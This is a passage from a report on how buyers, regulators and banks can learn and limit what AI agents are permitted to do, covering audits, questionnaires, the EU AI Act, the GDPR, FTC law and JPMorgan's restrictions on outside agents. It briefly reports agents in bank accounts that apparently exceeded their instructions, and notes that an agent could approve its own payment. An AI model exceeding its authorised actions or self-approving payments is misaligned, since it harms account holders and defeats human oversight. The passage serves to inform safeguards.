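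The instructions for auditors go further. Under AIS-11, auditors of a customer check whether it requires its vendors to supply "clear documentation of agentic features and the controls they implement". Auditors of the company that makes the application look at "the APIs they can call, and the actions they are authorized to perform", where "they" are the agents and APIs are the interfaces programs use to reach other services. This second wording, from Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)*, is close to the first row of the table. The same guidelines have auditors obtain an inventory of the product's AI tools, plugins and outside integrations, and compare it with the product's documentation. A vendor that has passed such an audit should already have most of a permission statement, and a buyer can ask for it.

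IAM-18 seems to contain an editing mistake. Its five audit steps for customers cover users' consent preferences, links between identities and activity logs, and anonymisation, but not tools or plugins. An auditor who followed the steps literally could pass a company on this control without checking which tools its agents can use.

### Whether questionnaires change anything

The best evidence on this comes from American local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, has a "FactSheet" of 23 open-ended questions that agencies ask AI vendors. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) analyses 39 completed FactSheets and reports interviews with nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

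Each answer received a score from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for and where it shouldn't be used, but even there only 16 of the 39 scored 3. On training data, 22 scored 1. More than half reported no performance results, and most of those named a measure such as accuracy but gave no number.

Vendors had several reasons to be vague. Completed FactSheets go into a searchable registry, so some vendors treated theirs as an advertisement. Others worried that competitors could obtain their answers through public-records laws. Many had built on another company's model and didn't know how that company had trained it. The coalition checks FactSheets mainly for completeness rather than accuracy.

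A question about an agent's actions might get better answers than these. Vendors shared the intended use more readily because it was less risky to disclose, and a list of actions is similarly low-risk. A vendor also has to know which tools it gave its agent, even if it knows nothing about the model's training data. But FactSheets cover AI products in general, so nobody has tested this.

The study is weak evidence that questionnaires change products or purchases, because it had no comparison group and didn't measure what agencies bought. One agency employee described a vendor that felt safe enough to give an imperfect answer, after which the two sides worked on the system together. The account is encouraging, but it is only one, and it comes from a coalition member. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as an assessment, and recommend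 combining it with audits, pilots or tests.

Google's warnings to Android developers had a much clearer effect, but Google ran the store and could compare each app with similar ones. A city that sends out a FactSheet can do neither, although it can refuse to buy. A questionnaire would probably have more influence if many large buyers rejected agents over the same answer, such as that sending cannot be switched off.

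Public buyers can also put requirements into the contract. The European model clauses for public purchases of AI, updated in 2025, largely follow the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They therefore entitle the buyer to instructions for use, but a buyer that also wants a list of what the agent can do should attach one as a schedule. The vendor would then be in breach of contract if the agent could do anything not on the list, so the schedule is a stronger tool than a questionnaire.

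### Ingredients without actions

Some buyers ask for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. When researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a company with such lists can quickly identify which of its products contain that component.

The US government's 2021 minimum for a software bill of materials has seven fields: the supplier, the component's name, its version, other identifiers, its dependencies, the list's author and the time it was written. None of them describes an action the software can take. If the developer of an office assistant let it send email using a library the product already contained, the bill of materials would stay the same.

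Bills of materials for AI also list models and datasets. SPDX, a common format, has a field for whether a system can decide or act without human involvement, which the vendor can answer with "yes", "no" or no assertion. The answer is useful, but it would be "yes" for both an agent that files newsletters and one that pays suppliers. CycloneDX, another format, can list the outside services that a product contacts and the direction of data flow. It could therefore show that an agent exchanges data with a mail service, but not whether the agent can send mail as well as read it. AgentBound's manifests have the same limitation.

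From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software and connected devices to draw up a bill of materials, but they won't have to give it to customers. A buyer who gets one will still need a separate list of the actions the agent is permitted to take.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 13 of the AI Act is the closest EU law comes to a compulsory permission statement. It requires providers to supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These must cover the system's "characteristics, capabilities and limitations of performance", the arrangements for human oversight, any changes the provider has planned, and, where relevant, how to collect and read the logs.

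The duty covers only high-risk systems. Most are meant for uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as screening job applicants, assessing creditworthiness or deciding on public benefits. Others are safety components of regulated products, such as machinery. The classification depends mainly on the decisions a system affects, and much less on the accounts it can access. An agent that ranks job applications is therefore probably covered, while one that reads mail, books meetings and orders stationery usually isn't, even if it could withdraw all the money from the company's bank account.

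The duty also isn't in force yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

It is unclear whether "capabilities" in Article 13 includes a list of actions. After the phrase "capabilities and limitations of performance", the article lists seven things to include, among them the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and the data the system needs. These items suit a system that produces a score or a recommendation, and the list does not mention tools, accounts or permissions. A vendor could argue that "of performance" limits the whole phrase to how well the system works.

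The better argument seems to be that the instructions must state what the agent can do. The word "including" shows that the list isn't exhaustive, and the instructions have to enable the customer to use the system appropriately. Article 14 also requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and stop it. They can't oversee an agent properly if they don't know that it can send rejection letters as well as rank applicants. But a court or regulator would have to accept this reading, and a vendor might satisfy it with a general phrase like "communicates with candidates".

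The Act is more explicit about the technical documentation that providers keep for the authorities, which must describe how the system interacts with outside hardware and software. So for a high-risk agent, a regulator may be able to read about connections that the customer's documentation leaves out.

Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system, to follow its instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. They must also tell employees before using such a system at work. Deployers can't comply with much of this if the instructions are vague, so they have good reason to press the vendor for clear ones before signing.

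Suppose a company buys the office assistant, a general-purpose agent that its vendor never intended for recruitment, and uses it to reject job applicants. Under Article 25, the company can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duty to write the instructions. The original vendor normally has to give the company the information it needs, unless the vendor has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A buyer should therefore check the vendor's terms for such an exclusion, as well as the vendor's list of actions.

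For ordinary office agents, data protection law is often more useful. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any vendor that handles personal data for a European company. The contract between the vendor and the customer must describe the nature and purpose of the processing, and the vendor needs the customer's authorisation to bring in subcontractors that handle the data. If that authorisation is general, the vendor must announce any changes to these subcontractors so that the customer can object. This makes the last row of the table largely a legal requirement, though the GDPR doesn't require a list of everything the agent can do.

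### Guidance from Spain, Singapore and NIST

On 27 October 2026 Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published ten recommendations for people who use AI assistants and agents. *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* (Hennis, 2026) summarises them. The AEPD advises users to give an agent read-only access where possible, limit it to particular folders or calendars, and turn on confirmation for sending, sharing, deleting, paying and accepting terms. It also advises against tasks that combine untrusted content, private data and the ability to act, which is close to Willison's "lethal trifecta".

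The guide also covers what providers should offer. Users should be able to understand the permissions, choose which high-impact actions need their confirmation, look back at what the agent has done, stop it at once, and find out who receives their data. Hennis suggests using the list as a purchasing checklist. It covers much of the table above, but a company would have to add notice of new tools and changed defaults.

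The recommendations are not binding, but the AEPD enforces the GDPR and could take action under it against a provider that conceals who receives personal data.

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, published in January 2026, is also voluntary. It recommends that organisations deploying agents, including agents they have bought, limit an agent's tools and data before using it, decide when a person must approve an action, and tell users what the agent can do and which data it can access. The framework is more direct than the AI Act about informing users, but it does not specify how detailed the information should be, so "manages your calendar" might be enough.

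The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, proposing to demonstrate how companies could apply existing standards. The centre invited comments on topics including how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. The paper creates no duties for vendors, but government contracts often incorporate NIST's work, which can then bind those who sign them.

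### When a permission statement is false

A vendor may break no law by publishing no permission statement, but it takes a greater legal risk if it publishes a false one. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a claim or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice. It doesn't have to prove the company meant to deceive anyone.

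In 2013 the FTC brought a case against the maker of a popular Android flashlight app, alleging that its privacy policy didn't disclose that the app sent users' precise location to advertising networks. The app must have declared location access in its manifest, so an accurate permission list didn't protect the developer from a complaint about a misleading policy.

By the same logic, a vendor that advertised an agent as unable to send mail would be in trouble if the agent could send it. "Read-only finance agent" might also mislead people if only the bank connector is read-only, as in Shane Mac's case, because the FTC considers the overall impression as well as the literal words.

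EU consumer law similarly prohibits false or deceptive information about a product's main characteristics if it is likely to affect a purchase. This law protects consumers, so a company that buys an agent relies mostly on its contract. A new EU directive on defective products, due to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. Courts will consider a product's presentation and instructions when judging whether it is defective. Someone whose family photos disappear after a vendor promised that its agent couldn't delete files might have a claim.

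These rules give vendors a reason to check what they publish, but also to publish less. "Actions in the browser" is much harder to prove false than "cannot send mail". Agent vendors' lawyers may well prefer the broad wording, as app developers seem to in their privacy policies. A buyer can counter this by requiring a specific list in the contract.

### JPMorgan and the agents it did not choose

All of this assumes that the organisation at risk is the one buying the agent. But when a bank's customer connects an agent to their account, the bank has no contract with the agent's vendor, can't send it a questionnaire, and may not know that the agent exists.

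On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told analysts that the bank would not let in "just any outside agent". PYMNTS's *Jamie Dimon Slams the Door on Rogue AI Agents* (2026) reports that outside agents may not move money or pay bills from customers' accounts. A month earlier, Meta had launched Muse, a personal agent that customers can link to their financial accounts through Plaid.

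The bank objects mainly to agents that log in with the customer's own password. Such an agent can do anything the customer can, and the bank can't know that the customer only wanted a summary of last month's spending. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the same point about companies' own systems, where a valid credential may let an agent in but doesn't establish which actions somebody has authorised. The bank could read Muse's permission statement, but it couldn't enforce the statement or tell whether the software in a given account was Muse.

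JPMorgan restricts agents, but they can still see some data, such as a balance, through a connector like Plaid, according to a CNBC report cited in *The Insider Problem* (Brown, 2026). This connection offers no way to pay anyone, so the limit doesn't depend on how the agent behaves.

The evidence that agents have misbehaved in bank accounts is thin. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) recounts an Axios report that large US banks had found outside agents in customers' accounts, and that some of these agents appeared to have exceeded their instructions. Reuters couldn't immediately verify the report, and Morgan Stanley, one of the banks named, said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. But a bank doesn't need to wait for losses before refusing access it can't limit, especially when it is unclear who would pay for them.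 JPMorgan's executives said customers could be liable for what an agent did with their login.

The bank also has commercial reasons to keep other companies' agents out. Brown notes that the bank is testing its own agent, Smart Cash, which predicts a customer's cash flow and moves money. Banks could also lose cheap deposits if agents move customers' savings to wherever interest is highest. American current accounts pay about 0.1% on average, while some online banks and investment platforms pay 3.3% to 5%, according to 中财网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The head of Wells Fargo calls that fear overblown, since customers can already move their money online in minutes. These motives don't make the security argument wrong, but they are reasons to ask whether a bank could offer something between read-only access and a full login.

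Scalable Capital, a German bank, opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok in August. The assistants can analyse a portfolio and place trades that the user approves, but *'You don't want rogue agents'* (Hong, 2026) reports that they can't make payments or withdraw money. The American broker Charles Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that try to log in as customers, and 中财网 reports that it plans to offer outside models balances and research, but no transfers, through its own MCP server. In both cases the company that holds the accounts decides which actions agents can take, so it can publish an accurate list of them and enforce it, whichever agent the customer chooses.

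Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy with Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service. A personal agent would use it to identify itself to a business and get the customer's permission. Poppy would help with agents that use it, but Loosemore (2026) warns in *Know Your Agent* that many may not, because an agent working in the customer's own browser can look exactly like the customer. JPMorgan's spokesperson told Hong that the bank refuses such agents "when we detect" them, so some presumably get through.

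Loosemore therefore recommends two kinds of protection. A service should check who runs an agent and what its owner allowed, when the agent provides evidence of this. It should also safeguard consequential actions with spending caps, a fresh confirmation from the customer, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. The second kind works even if the service can't tell whether a person or a program is making the request. But the confirmation would have to reach the customer through a channel the agent doesn't control, or the agent could approve its own payment.

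The refusal also affects what agent vendors can truthfully publish. A statement that an agent "pays your bills" may be true for customers of one bank but not another, and a bank's decision can make it false overnight. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks restricted access. A vendor's list of actions therefore needs to name the outside services each action depends on, and a buyer should check with those services before paying for the feature.
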